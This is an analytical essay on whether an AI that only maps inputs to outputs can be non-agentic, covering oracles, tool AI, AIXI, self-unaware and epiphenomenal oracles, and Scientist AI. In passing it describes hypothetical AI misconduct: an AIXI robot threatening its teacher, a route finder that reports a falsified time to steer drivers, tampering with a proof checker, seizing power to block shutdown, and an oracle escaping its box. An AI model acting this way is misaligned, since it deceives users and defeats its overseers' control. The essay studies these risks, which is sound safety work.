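# Can an AI that only maps inputs to outputs, with no model of time or causation, be non-agentic?

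## What the claim says and the terms it uses

In artificial intelligence, an agent is roughly a system that pursues goals by acting on its surroundings. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns agents, because a capable system with a goal may have reason to gather resources or deceive its overseers when doing so helps it reach that goal. Some researchers have therefore looked for kinds of AI that would be useful without being agents. A recurring suggestion is that a program's form can rule out agency, so that a program that only takes an input and returns an output is no more an agent than a calculator is.

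The argument is that a system that only maps inputs to outputs lacks the representations an agent needs. It doesn't represent time, so it has no notion of a later moment when things could be better or worse. It doesn't represent causes, so it can't work out that one answer would change something that another would leave alone. It doesn't represent a world outside its task, so it can't have goals about that world. Planning and wanting both require these representations, so the conclusion is that the system is not an agent.

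The argument took shape in the debate about oracles, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for AI systems that only answer questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum that hosted much of this debate, describes a taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser in which a question-answerer without goals is merely "a calculator of outputs based on inputs". This conclusion follows from his definition, which reserves the term "true AI" for goal-directed agents. The same entry reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued the opposite. He reasoned that an intelligent oracle must select the few correct beliefs from many incorrect ones, so it has correct beliefs as its goal, and more computing power would serve that goal. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity that worked on AI risk, Karnofsky (2012) distinguished agents from "tool" AI, which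 calculates and displays options and leaves the acting to people. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, people began to apply the argument to language models, which on this view merely complete text.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, describes a recent version of the claim, in which a system would predict agents, actions and consequences without selecting its own outputs to achieve anything. Unlike the system in this report's question, it would have a detailed model of time and causation. Two people can therefore agree that a function "is not an agent" for almost entirely different reasons.

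### A route finder in three versions

Suppose a program helps drivers reach a town's railway station by one of two roads. Road A takes 20 minutes and Road B takes 25.

The graph version stores the town as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, with a number on each line. It adds up the numbers along each path and returns the path with the smallest total, which is Road A. The numbers could also be prices or kilometres, since nothing in the program marks them as time.

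The forecasting version takes in the hour, the weather and a log of past trips, and predicts how long the drive on each road will take this evening. It displays 20 minutes for road A and 25 for road B.

The steering version also predicts what drivers will do when they see the display. Suppose showing 20 minutes for Road A and 25 for Road B would send every user down Road A, which would then take 30 minutes. Showing 25 for both would split the users evenly, and A would take 22 minutes and B 25. The average trip lasts 30 minutes after the first display and 23.5 after the second, so the steering version shows 25 for both. Its figure for Road A is three minutes too high, and it shows that figure because of how drivers will respond to it.

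### The terms

A pure function is a computation whose output depends only on its input and which has no other effects. Picking the larger of two numbers is a pure function, but a program that reads the clock or writes to a file is not. Programmers can write all three route finders as pure functions if the input includes the log, the hour and the weather. A language model with fixed weights is close to a pure function. Given a text, it computes a probability for each possible next fragment, and the same text yields the same probabilities. A program then usually draws the next fragment at random, but the random numbers can also be counted as input.

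State is information that a system keeps from one call (one run of the function) to the next. Whether a system has state depends partly on what we count as part of the system. For example, a pure function can return an updated memory along with its answer, and a second program can pass that memory back to the function at the next call. The two programs together have state, even though the function alone does not.

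In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define an oracle as an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They thought that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but still potentially dangerous. (Oracles in computability theory are unrelated. Arbital describes them as black boxes that instantly solve a mathematical problem which may be beyond any computer.) An oracle's answers can still affect the world through the people who read them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his co-authors concede that even a question-answering oracle may be viewed as an agent that interacts with its environment indirectly.

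A predictor is a system trained or built to estimate what is likely, not to bring anything about. LessWrong's entry describes it as taking a body of data and producing a probability distribution over possible future data. The forecasting version of the route finder is a predictor. It is also an oracle if drivers query it, because "oracle" describes the channel through which a system acts, not its job.

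A world model is an internal representation that a system can use to work out how things outside it are or will be. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, in its chapter *Intelligent Agents*, divides this knowledge into two kinds. The first is about how the world evolves by itself, such as that an overtaking car will generally be closer behind than it was a moment ago. The second is about what the system's own actions do, such as that turning the wheel clockwise turns the car to the right. The forecasting version has only the first kind.

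Planning is choosing a course of action by working out what each alternative would lead to. Russell and Norvig contrast it with reflex, using the example of a driver who sees brake lights ahead. A reflex driver brakes at the sight of the lights, while a planning driver reasons that the car in front will slow down and that only braking will avoid a collision. By this definition, even the graph version plans in a limited sense, since it compares routes and picks one for the driver. But it does not plan its own outputs, because it never compares what would happen if it displayed Road A with what would happen if it displayed Road B.

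A causal model is a world model that lets us predict what would happen if something were different, not just what tends to occur together. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, writes this difference in notation. *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of *y* given that we observe *x*, and *P*(*y* | do(*x*)) is the probability of *y* given that we intervene to set *x*.

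The two quantities can differ on Road B. Suppose half of all days are wet, and B takes 21 minutes on dry days and 29 on wet ones. Drivers favour B in the wet, so three quarters of the logged trips on B fall on wet days. A logged trip on B is therefore evidence of rain, and the average one lasts 27 minutes. But a driver sent down B on a random day should expect a 25-minute trip, because sending someone there does not make rain more likely.

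Pearl's formula for such a case weights each kind of weather *z* by how common it is overall, instead of by how common it is among the trips on B:

*P*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ_z *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) *P*(*z*)

Every term on the right side of the formula comes from observation, but the formula relies on the causal assumption that the weather affects both the choice of road and the travel time and that nothing else affects both. Pearl holds that no amount of passive observation alone can supply such knowledge. It can come from a controlled trial or from a system trying out its own actions. Pearl places counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case had someone acted differently, on a level above seeing and doing.

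### The functional form excludes nothing

The first step of the inference gives no reason to call a system non-agentic, because every agent can be described as a function from inputs to outputs. Russell and Norvig describe the behaviour of every agent by an "agent function", which maps the complete history of what the agent has perceived to an action. An artificial intelligence course at Drake University teaches the same definition. In the mathematical literature on ideal agents, *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) similarly defines a policy as a function from a history of actions and perceptions to the next action.

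Russell and Norvig distinguish the agent function, which maps inputs to outputs, from the agent program, which implements it. In their example, a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. An engineer could implement this function as a lookup table, a rule of a few lines, or a planner that simulates each move and arrives at the same choices. All three would give the same outputs for the same inputs, so calling a system "only a function" doesn't settle whether it plans. A lookup table is infeasible for larger problems. One for chess would need at least 10^150 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, so any program that plays well must choose its moves by some more compact method.

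AIXI makes the point at the other extreme. It is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, due to Marcus Hutter, and Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in a single line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that might be the environment. A universal computer *U* runs *q* on the agent's actions *a* and produces observations *o* and rewards *r*. The formula keeps only programs that reproduce the history so far and gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^−ℓ, so simpler programs count for more. The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present cycle *k* to the last cycle *m*. The alternating max and Σ signs represent the agent's planning. Each max picks the agent's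 best action at that point, and each Σ averages over what the environment might return.

The left side of the AIXI formula is a single action, which depends only on the history so far once the computer *U* and the lifetime *m* are fixed. AIXI therefore "only maps inputs to outputs", yet it is about as pure a case of goal-seeking as anyone has defined. Hutter says a robot with an AIXI brain might, among other things, manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward.

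*From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that neither AIXI nor the measure of intelligence for which it is the upper bound is computable, so nobody can run AIXI. This limits what we can learn about machines from AIXI, but it does not make the argument from form sound. Hutter also reports a computable approximation of AIXI that learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple kind of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. This approximation also picks its actions based on its history.

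The converse inference also fails. Russell and Norvig remark that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when given "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They treat "agent" as a tool for analysing systems, not as a strict division of the world into agents and non-agents. Others have proposed stricter, formal tests of agency, but a test based only on whether a system computes a function would give every system the same result.

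### Six properties in one claim

Any force the argument has must come from what people assume beyond the fact that the system maps inputs to outputs. The claim combines six properties. Simple programs often have all six, which may be why people treat them as one, but none of them implies the other five.

1. Functional form: the output depends only on the input, and computing it changes nothing else. AIXI has this property and lacks the rest. The formula is a function of the history, but the agent stores that history, reckons in cycles, models its environment and the effects of its actions, and picks those actions for their reward.

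2. No state between calls. Imagine a self-driving taxi that wipes its memory after every decision, then reads its clock and cameras afresh, works out where each turn would take it, and steers. It remembers nothing, but it plans, and it moves a car through traffic.

3. No representation of time. A medical program could hold a causal diagram in which its own advice is one of the variables, give whichever advice makes recovery most probable, and add each case to its records. The diagram has arrows from causes to effects, but no dates or durations.

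4. No causal model of its own outputs. A shop's pricing program might follow the calendar and forecast the weather, yet set prices by a cruder rule: raise the odds of any price that preceded good takings, and lower the odds of the others. It stores no estimate of what a given price would earn. Results shape its prices all the same.

5. No representation of a world beyond the task. A chess engine searches through its own moves and the opponent's replies, keeps a store of positions it has already evaluated, and picks the move that leads to the best position. Nothing in it refers to anything off the board.

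6. Outputs not chosen for their consequences. Bengio's Predictor is meant to be the example: it would model the world, including agents and what they bring about, but, as *AI Safety* (2026) describes the design, training would not reward its predictions according to their effects after deployment. Whether training can deliver such a system is a separate matter.

The three route finders, each written as a pure function that keeps nothing between calls, divide as follows.

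| Property | Graph version | Forecasting version | Steering version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional form | yes | yes | yes |
| No state between calls | yes | yes | yes |
| No representation of time | yes | no | no |
| No causal model of its own outputs | yes | yes | no |
| No representation of a world beyond the task | yes | no | no |
| Outputs not chosen for their consequences | yes | yes | no |

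A driver who knew only that the program maps inputs to outputs would have the information in the first row, but could not tell whether the 25 minutes on the screen was a forecast or a number chosen to influence the driver.

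## The case that a system ignorant of time, causes and the world is not an agent

Because every agent also computes a function, a good case for calling some system a non-agent has to rest on what happens inside it. People on LessWrong worked out much of that case between 2012 and 2019, in posts and long comment threads about whether advanced AI would come with goals of its own. The full argument is spread over several texts, but the pieces fit together like this:

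1. The dangerous thing about an agent is foresight. It picks its outputs by working out what each one would do to the world.
2. Foresight takes more than a powerful search. It also takes a model of the world, a place in that model for the system's own outputs, and a measure of which outcomes are better.
3. A more powerful search does not supply those parts. Someone has to build them, and each is hard to build.
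4. A system can lack one or more of the parts and still solve problems that people care about.
5. Such a system does not pick its outputs for what they will do to the world. If it causes harm, it does so by accident, and it has no plan that would carry the harm further.

AIXI is not a counterexample, because it has all the parts that such a system lacks. The argument is more open to doubt in assuming that the missing parts won't emerge unintentionally and that accidents will stay small.

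### A program that finds maxima

The plainest example is a general-purpose optimiser. *Using computers to find a cure*, a LessWrong post from this debate, describes a program that takes a complete formal description of a process and returns settings at which the process yields a high value. If *D* is the set of permitted settings and *f* gives each of them a number, an ideal version returns

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in D} f(x)$$

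In the comments, the post's author describes it as a programming interface. The user supplies a data structure, which fixes *D*, and code that assigns a number to each instance of that structure. The program returns the instance with the largest number.

Someone who typed "cure cancer" into this program would get an error message. The program has no goal, and until a user supplies *D* and *f*, it has nothing that a goal could refer to. So the user first writes a crude biochemical model of healthy cells and cancer cells. The settings are the chemicals one could add to the cells. For *f*, the author suggests multiplying two fractions: the share of cancer cells the chemicals badly disrupt and the share of healthy cells they don't. A poison that destroys every cell scores 1 × 0 = 0, and plain water scores 0 × 1 = 0. A compound that disrupts 90% of the cancer cells and spares 80% of the healthy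 ones scores 0.72.

This answers a common worry that an AI told to cure cancer would kill everybody, because dead people don't have cancer. The model doesn't include people, so none of its settings represents killing them. The program could still return a chemical that kills patients, for instance through heart damage that the cell model leaves out. But researchers could discover that in testing, and nothing in the program would hinder them.

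A commenter called Dmytry made the same point with an aeroplane wing. An optimiser can improve a simulated wing by running a fluid simulator an enormous number of times and keeping the shape that performs best. Dmytry thought people confused this wing with a real one, as if the program were already improving something in the world. To improve a real wing without real trials, a system would need a model of the world, a way to connect the model's symbols to real things, a search inside the model, and a way to build the result.

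The wing simulator represents time and causes, since it models air moving over the wing from one moment to the next. So ignorance of time and causation can't be what makes it harmless. It does lack any representation of its own output as an event in the world.

### What a goal about the real world would need

The world model is perhaps the easiest part to add, because an optimiser can help build one. The user sets *f* to measure how well a candidate model fits the data, and the program returns the model that fits best. This search maximises fit without ranking states of the world as better or worse.

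A measure of better and worse is harder to define. A paperclip is easy to define in a toy simulation, where wire with fixed properties comes off an endless spool, but much harder in a model that a program has learned, because nobody has labelled the part that corresponds to paperclips.

The system also has to locate itself in its model of the world. One commenter proposed a goal that seemed easy to formalise, which was to find a proof of theorem *X*, using outside resources if necessary, given a simple mathematical prior (a starting set of probabilities) over possible worlds. The post's author replied that nobody can specify an unknown proof as a state of the world to aim for. The goal would have to be something like "the proof checker reports success", and the obvious way to reach it is to tamper with the checker. Unless the model treats the system's own hardware as part of the physical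 world, the system can't predict what damage to that hardware would do.

These difficulties mostly show that a goal-seeking system would be hard to build well. A system that tampers with its proof checker fails as a mathematician, but it is still acting on the world.

How *f* treats time can determine whether acting on the world would improve an answer's score. In another thread, a sceptic joked that a superintelligent Google Maps, asked for the fastest route to a McDonald's, would turn the user's home into one, and a more worried commenter took the joke seriously. If *f* measures the distance to a restaurant that existed when the user asked, no answer can shorten that distance, however persuasive. If *f* measures the distance to a restaurant that exists when the user arrives, an answer that led someone to build a closer one would score higher. The program would find that answer only if *f*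 also accounted for people's reactions to answers.

The same optimiser can take both kinds of function. Suppose we give it the town's graph from the route-finder example and let *f* be the negative of the travel time along a path. It returns Road A. Now suppose we give it the two possible displays and let *f* be the negative of the average trip time after drivers have read the display. It returns the display with 25 minutes for both roads. This is the steering version of the route finder, with the optimiser's code unchanged. So whether a maximiser is ignorant of the world depends on whether the function it is given is about the world.

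Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, argued in the comments on *Using computers to find a cure* that a lathe can only hurt its operator, but a powerful optimiser could take over the world as part of a larger AI, through economic competition if not by force. He doubted that everyone with access to such an optimiser would be careful. He then asked whether the author assumed that nobody would build AIs that make models and optimise over them "in a closed loop", or that such AIs would be infeasible or uncompetitive.

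The author answered that closed-loop systems would arrive late and add no new problem-solving ability, because their thinking would come from optimisers and model-builders that people already used as tools. The author compared such a system to a perfectly selfish person of average intelligence born into a society of trained specialists, and said no one would care. The author also argued that people can inspect a model they didn't write by hand, because they can place a virtual camera inside any competent model of physics.

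This reply largely grants that someone could close the loop, but predicts that they would gain little by it. That prediction is about engineering and economics, and it doesn't follow from what an optimiser is. Developers have since put a great deal of work into AI agents that act in a loop, so plenty of them evidently expect to gain something.

Another defence is that a program should do better on technical work if it uses all its computing power on the problem and none on modelling how people will react to its answer. This is persuasive for programs that design wings, but less so for language models, which can't leave people out because they learn by predicting what people write.

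### Karnofsky's tool

Karnofsky's tool AI does reason about actions and their results. In his critique of the Singularity Institute, he described the tool and the agent as two-step procedures. Both first calculate which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a data set *D*. The agent then executes *A*. The tool instead summarises the calculation for a user, including what *A* is, which intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions would also give a high *P*.

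Karnofsky argued that in most or all modern software the calculation is a separate step, so programmers can choose what follows it. In his view, neither of the tool's two steps is an instruction to maximise a parameter, and nor is their combination. He therefore called it a category error to say such a program "wants" something, and he saw no reason to expect its summaries to be deceptive.

So the tool does plan. Karnofsky's reason for calling it a non-agent is that the plan concerns what the *user* might do. The tool's own output is the summary, and a separate procedure writes it. The difference shows up if we write *s* for the summary:

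- Separated: find A* = argmax_A P(A), then let s be a plain description of A*.
- Joined: find s* = argmax_s P(what the reader does after reading s).

A commenter objected that for a system that talks to people, speaking is already a kind of acting. Suppose a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program counts any correct and cheap answer as a success. It might reply that the patient will soon die in terrible pain. If that reply drives the patient to suicide, the program would count it as a success, because the prediction came true and the disease is gone at no cost.

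A defender of the tool replied that this story assumes a design that combines choosing an answer with choosing how to present it. A tool would keep the two choices separate, and programmers would have to specifically build a system that combined them. The defender also conceded that the more precisely one defines a tool, the less confident one can be that most powerful AIs will be tools.

Another commenter in these threads made the general point that some systems only draw predictions from what they have stored, while planners also contain free variables, which they set to satisfy a criterion. The commenter added that a planning module does not arise "magically" in an AI that doesn't have one.

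AIXI ranks futures by how useful and how probable they are. Removing the rewards and the max signs from its formula leaves only the probabilities. The result is a predictor that may predict all kinds of consequences without ranking them by usefulness.

That argument is convincing when engineers have written every part of the system themselves. It is less convincing for a large neural network, because training determines what the network computes, and researchers disagree about whether training can produce a planner inside the network that nobody intended.

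People can also undo Karnofsky's separation easily. As another commenter pointed out, if a program can display a plan, a programmer can make it execute the plan instead. The writer Gwern Branwen has argued that agents would outcompete tools anyway. Neither point implies that the tool itself is an agent, but both suggest that people might not leave it as a tool for long.

### Byrnes's self-unaware oracle

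In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2019) tried to identify the one piece of knowledge that a safe oracle would have to lack. He called a system self-unaware if its world model does not contain the system, any part of it, or any of its consequences as "specially-flagged entities". Such a system could still know a great deal about time, causes and people. Byrnes imagined training it to fill in missing bits of data, perhaps from the whole internet.

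Suppose the system runs on a supercomputer in Mexico. Its world model might include an AI project on that supercomputer, learned from news stories, but nothing in the model would identify the project as the system itself. A traditional reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error from rewards, is self-aware in this sense, because its models have a special category for its own actions.

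People would query the oracle through a separate, simple program. To look for a cure for cancer, this program would search the world model for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure in the next ten years. The answer might be that a university scientist combines immune therapy X with blood therapy Y and finds that the combination cures all cancers. People would then try it themselves. The search ranks scenarios by their probability in the model, so what readers will do after seeing a scenario does not raise its rank.

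Byrnes considered two ways this might go wrong. The most likely scenario in which nobody has cancer might be one where a plague has wiped out humanity. Or the description of a promising therapy might leave out that it starts a plague, because the search treated this as an irrelevant detail. He proposed asking follow-up questions about side effects and checking that the scenario's probability was not extremely small. He expected the answers to be imperfect but not manipulative.

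A second query could force the oracle to predict its own answer. If it has become famous for its cancer cure and still reads the news, the most likely scenario it finds for curing Alzheimer's disease may be that scientists in Mexico ask their oracle. It would then have to predict what it will say from the outside, as it would for anyone else. Byrnes suggested asking only for scenarios in which the discoverers have no access to an AI oracle.

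#### The example he withdrew

Byrnes originally counted any system as self-unaware if it takes inputs, performs a deterministic computation with no further input from the environment, and returns an output. He reasoned that a computable function has the same value wherever someone computes it, and even if nobody does. This is close to the inference from functional form that began the debate.

A reader replied that a traditional reinforcement-learning agent can be a deterministic computation, since it is a program running on chips that follow a fixed specification. The reader added that the argument would also imply that humans are not deterministic systems, which seemed too strong a conclusion. Byrnes said he had meant to contrast a single computation with an agent that computes, receives new input that depends on its actions, and computes again. But he added a note to the post saying the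 example was wrong by the definition he used everywhere else.

He was right to withdraw it, because his definition concerns the contents of the world model, and a deterministic program can contain a world model in which its own actions have a special place.

Byrnes also corrected an example about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simple ones. He had written that a hypercomputer using this method would not conclude that it was a hypercomputer using Solomonoff induction. He later noted that the hypercomputer chooses a predictive algorithm, and that the question is whether the chosen algorithm is self-unaware, which he no longer found obvious. Similarly, engineers may understand a neural network's training method well and still not know what the trained network represents.

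#### Whether anyone could build it

The reader who objected to the deterministic example also argued more broadly that a system often predicts the world better if it accounts for its own effects on the world, so training for accuracy might favour a model that includes the system itself. The reader did not dispute that a self-unaware oracle would be safe, but said that we have no idea how to build one, and saw no way to tell in advance whether a system would turn out self-unaware.

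Byrnes replied that to learn what its outputs do, a system would have to know both that it produced a certain output, such as writing a 0 into a register, and what happened in the world as a result. Another commenter had suggested withholding all data that the system had influenced, but doubted that this was feasible. The commenter had worked for an advertising company that removed personal details from its data to a legal standard, and the company later found that it could still narrow any customer down to about three people. Byrnes agreed that this approach was very hard and proposed blocking the system's knowledge of its own operations instead. Engineers would label some variables as belonging to the world model and others as self-knowledge, then formally verify that the two never mixed.

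He sketched one way to do this, which he called possible but not realistic. Engineers write down a vast collection of world models, none of which contains anything labelled "me" or "my actions", and give them equal starting probabilities. A simple controller then runs each model forward, compares its prediction with the next bit of data, and adjusts the probabilities. If the controller follows Bayes's rule, the weight of model *i* changes as follows when bit *b* arrives:

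$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\,p_i(b)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(b)}$$

Here *p*_i(*b*) is the probability that model *i* assigned to the bit. Models that predicted the bit well gain weight, and the others lose it. After 100,000 years of YouTube videos and every document ever written, the controller returns the best model.

In this design the engineers decide what the candidate models can contain, so they can leave out a label for the system. They don't have this control when they train a large neural network. They choose its general structure and a measure of error, and training adjusts the numbers inside the network in whatever way reduces that error. So the reader's objection still applies to the kind of system Byrnes expected people to build, a descendant of the language model GPT-2.

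Byrnes's view became more cautious. In the original thread, he agreed that his definitions weren't quite right and his arguments weren't airtight. In a later discussion, he denied that self-unawareness should be the default assumption about such systems. He still thought researchers should study it because he saw it as a route to strong safety guarantees, though he could not be certain it was possible.

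#### Two levels of optimisation

Other critics asked whether a system needs to know about itself in order to do harm. Evolution doesn't represent itself at all, one of them observed, yet it produces creatures that preserve themselves and gather resources. In response, Byrnes distinguished systems by how they come to take actions with "good" consequences, where "good" means good by some fixed criterion:

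| | How often the action occurs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-optimisation | No more often than chance | A rock |
| Level-1 optimisation | No more often than chance at first, but once the action has occurred it tends to recur | Evolving bacteria |
| Level-2 optimisation | More often than chance from the start, because of foresight and planning | A human |

He combined this with a distinction between "Algorithm Land", which contains abstract things such as variables and functions, and the "Real World", which contains atoms. A running program is always in both. When a chess program finds a brilliant move, it has done something important in Algorithm Land, but the Real World contains only the ordinary switching of some transistors. A program that used its memory chips to transmit manipulative radio signals would have a large effect in the Real World, but its operations would be meaningless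 in Algorithm Land.

A chess program is a Level-2 optimiser because it looks ahead and plans, but it plans only in Algorithm Land. Byrnes contrasted this with the usual disaster stories, such as one in which an AI that maximises a number in register 94 overwrites the register, seizes its building and the power grid so that no one can switch it off, and then designs killer nanomachines. Each step works through physical causes, and the sequence is astronomically unlikely to happen by chance. Only Level-2 optimisation in the Real World would produce it, and Byrnes thought this required both a world model and knowledge of how the algorithm relates to the world.

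This is the best defence of the claim that a system ignorant of the world is safe, because it explains why intelligence in one domain need not carry over to another. But Byrnes conceded that Level-1 optimisation through real-world causes *always* occurs, with or without a world model. He thought it was much easier to control. The shop's pricing program, which repeats prices that preceded good takings, is an example of Level-1 optimisation.

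How reassuring this is depends on how much trial and error can achieve. One critic imagined a program that only tries to set memory bits to zero and happens upon one security hole after another until it does enormous damage, though he admitted that this scenario required a lot of luck. Evolution is a more serious example. It began as Level-1 optimisation and eventually produced humans, who plan. This took billions of years and a whole planet, but a training process can run through trials far faster than bacteria can.

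Another comment proposed that the central issue was agency rather than self-awareness, and defined an agent as something that chooses actions for their predicted consequences. An agent in this sense needs a set of available actions, a world model with a free parameter for the action, and a criterion for judging the results. A system that chose its text by predicting what the text would bring about would be an agent even if its memory didn't contain the sentence "I am running on this specific computer", and storing that sentence would not be enough to make a system an agent. Byrnes found this reasonable but remained unsure what might happen once a model-builder included itself in its models. He also hoped engineers could verify self-unawareness without understanding how the rest of the system worked.

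### An oracle that believes it has no effects

The LessWrong user SilentCal (2018) had earlier proposed giving the oracle a false belief about itself. *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box* starts from a known flaw in AIXI, which does not treat its own computation as part of the physical world and so can't conclude that dropping an anvil on its hardware would stop it from working. This would be a serious defect in a robot, but SilentCal thought a similar flaw might keep an oracle in its "box", the barriers that confine it to answering questions.

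The oracle would be certain that its actions can affect neither the world it observes nor its own internal state. Philosophers call something epiphenomenal if it has causes but no effects, hence the title. The oracle would still try to write correct answers, but only because it valued correct output for its own sake. It would not expect the answers to influence the researchers.

SilentCal considered what would happen if the oracle escaped by accident. Suppose it needs a calculation that is too slow for its hardware, and it happens to create a global network of hijacked computers that does the work and sends back the result. An ordinary goal-directed system might learn from this that escaping is useful. The epiphenomenal oracle can't conclude that its own action produced the result, so it would probably infer that the outside world contains a physical AI just like itself, which *falsely* believes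 that it has no effects.

This explanation carries its own risk. The oracle might treat its choices as linked to those of its supposed twin, and so take the steps it would want the twin to take to escape. Because the twin is really the oracle itself, the oracle would then escape. SilentCal's answer was to use causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes. Such an oracle would welcome the twin's efforts to escape but regard its own as wasted. The twin would reason the same way, so neither would try.

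The belief does not make the answers safe. If someone asks whether a bank will fail and the twin announces that it will, customers will withdraw their money and the bank will fail, so "it will fail" is also the accurate answer for the oracle. The oracle can therefore give a self-fulfilling prophecy while assuming that its own words change nothing. SilentCal accepted this and said that the design would need a separate mechanism to make the answers safe. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises the similar concern that judging any oracle on predictive accuracy gives it an incentive to make the world more predictable.

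Unlike the function maximiser, this oracle has a goal and chooses what to do in light of it. SilentCal calls it an agent when working out which answers it would give. The false belief removes one reason for acting on the outside world, but the goal remains, so the proposal supports the claim that the oracle can be contained more than the claim that it is not an agent. One commenter worried that if the AI escaped, its mistaken picture of the world could make it more dangerous. SilentCal was more concerned that the mistake would correct itself, for instance if the oracle built a helper program that tried things at random and repeated whatever worked. A false belief could not protect against a system that worked entirely by trial and error, since such a system can exploit its effects on the world without believing that it has any.

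## The case that a system can understand time and causes and still not be an agent

Byrnes and SilentCal both tried to make an oracle safe by controlling what it knows or believes about itself. Other researchers think a system can know any amount about time and causes, including how people will react to its answers, and still not be an agent. They think agency depends on whether anything selects the system's outputs for their consequences. A system is consequence-blind if nothing selects its outputs this way.

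A weather forecaster may know that a storm warning will empty the beaches, but she issues it because a storm is likely. She would issue the same warning if it filled the beaches instead.

Under this view, engineers don't have to hide facts from a system that reads the internet. But consequence-blindness may be harder to check than ignorance. An inspector could at least test for ignorance by searching the system's world model for a representation of the system itself. Finding out whether a system chooses its outputs for their effects requires understanding how it chooses them, or how training shaped it.

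### An agent with some steps missing

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Advanced nonagent*, divided the work of a standard agent into five steps:

1. It observes the world.
2. It turns those observations into a model.
3. It uses the model to predict what each available action or policy would do.
4. It picks one by applying a utility function, which scores the predicted consequences.
5. It carries out its choice.

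The agent then looks at the results and starts again. An "advanced nonagent" is a cognitively powerful program that carries out some of these steps but not all. The forecasting route finder takes in data and models the traffic, but it never considers alternative displays. The steering version carries out all five steps, and it acts by putting figures on a screen.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is an oracle that writes plans for people to carry out. Let *U* be the utility of the outcome and π a plan. An ordinary agent that could act only by writing plans would score each one by E[*U* | do(π)], the utility it expects once it has written the plan. The planning oracle uses a different score:

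$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(\pi),\ \text{people carry out } \pi]$$

Suppose plan X would save 1,000 lives but has a 10% chance of adoption, while plan Y would save 300 and has a 90% chance. The ordinary agent expects to save 100 lives with X and 270 with Y, so it writes Y. It might do better still by writing X and making it more persuasive, perhaps with false promises, since each extra percentage point of adoption adds ten expected lives. The planning oracle writes X because its score doesn't depend on the chance of adoption, so it gains nothing from persuasion. This scoring rule formalizes Karnofsky's separation between finding a plan and presenting it.

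Yudkowsky's other example is a program that imitates a human. Its output is meant to be indistinguishable from the human's, and it forecasts consequences only where that helps predict what the human would do.

He doubted that such designs would be both safe and useful, and imagined several ways they could fail. Restricting an AI to a text channel changes nothing inside it, so it may treat text as its means of acting and its readers as part of the environment to optimise. An AI that only computes probabilities might be safe but useless, because it could not choose its thoughts for what they would achieve and so might manage its own thinking badly. A program that imitates people might have to imitate their planning, along with the dangers of planning. Trial-and-error training might produce planning that its designers never see.

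Yudkowsky wanted anyone proposing a nonagent to explain which parts of agency cause which dangers and which parts the task requires. He also suspected that the steps of the standard agent belong together so naturally that any design separating them will feel forced, but he did not prove that separating them is impossible.

### A free parameter and a criterion

The definition of agency that a commenter proposed under Byrnes's post gives a more compact test. In symbols, with *a* as the world model's free parameter, *A* as the set of available actions and *V* as the criterion, an agent chooses

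$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A}\ \mathbb{E}[V \mid \mathrm{do}(a)]$$

The graph version of the route finder has a free parameter, the path, and a criterion, the total travel time. But the path is the driver's action, not the program's. The forecasting version has no free parameter, since it computes one pair of numbers and shows them. In the steering version, *a* is the display and *V* is the negative of the average trip time, so this version is a very limited agent by this test.

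A fourth version has the free parameter but not the criterion. Suppose the town's traffic office extends the forecasting version with a model of how drivers respond, so that staff can enter a possible display and see its predicted effect. For the two displays compared earlier, the program predicts average trips of 30 and 23.5 minutes. It models its influence on drivers as fully as the steering version does, but it does not rank the two results, and the staff decide what to show.

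Adding the criterion would take a line of code. The commenter expected that once a powerful model of the whole world existed, someone would very soon build an agent around it, and so thought research on making agents safe was more promising.

### What Scientist AI is meant to lack

Bengio and his co-authors proposed a consequence-blind system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The name refers to an idealised scientist who explains the world without trying to change it. Booth (2025) reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* that Bengio had launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to create it.

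The proposal treats agency as a matter of degree that rests on three "pillars". Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the means of acting on the world, and a person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent they are. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. The proposal argues that the dangers it describes require all three, so removing any one should prevent most kinds of loss of control. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could act only by reporting probabilities.

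Their notion of a goal is broad. A chess program has one because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns from an ordinary accuracy score has none, but it would acquire a preference if its designers gave one class double weight. Suppose ice forms on a road on 20% of nights. With the usual logarithmic score, the best report is 20%. If nights with ice count twice, the best report becomes 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or 33%. The extra 13 points reflect what the designers care about, since the observations have not changed. By the same reasoning, the authors say a language model trained only to match human text is not goal-directed, but developers typically make it so when they later reward the answers people like.

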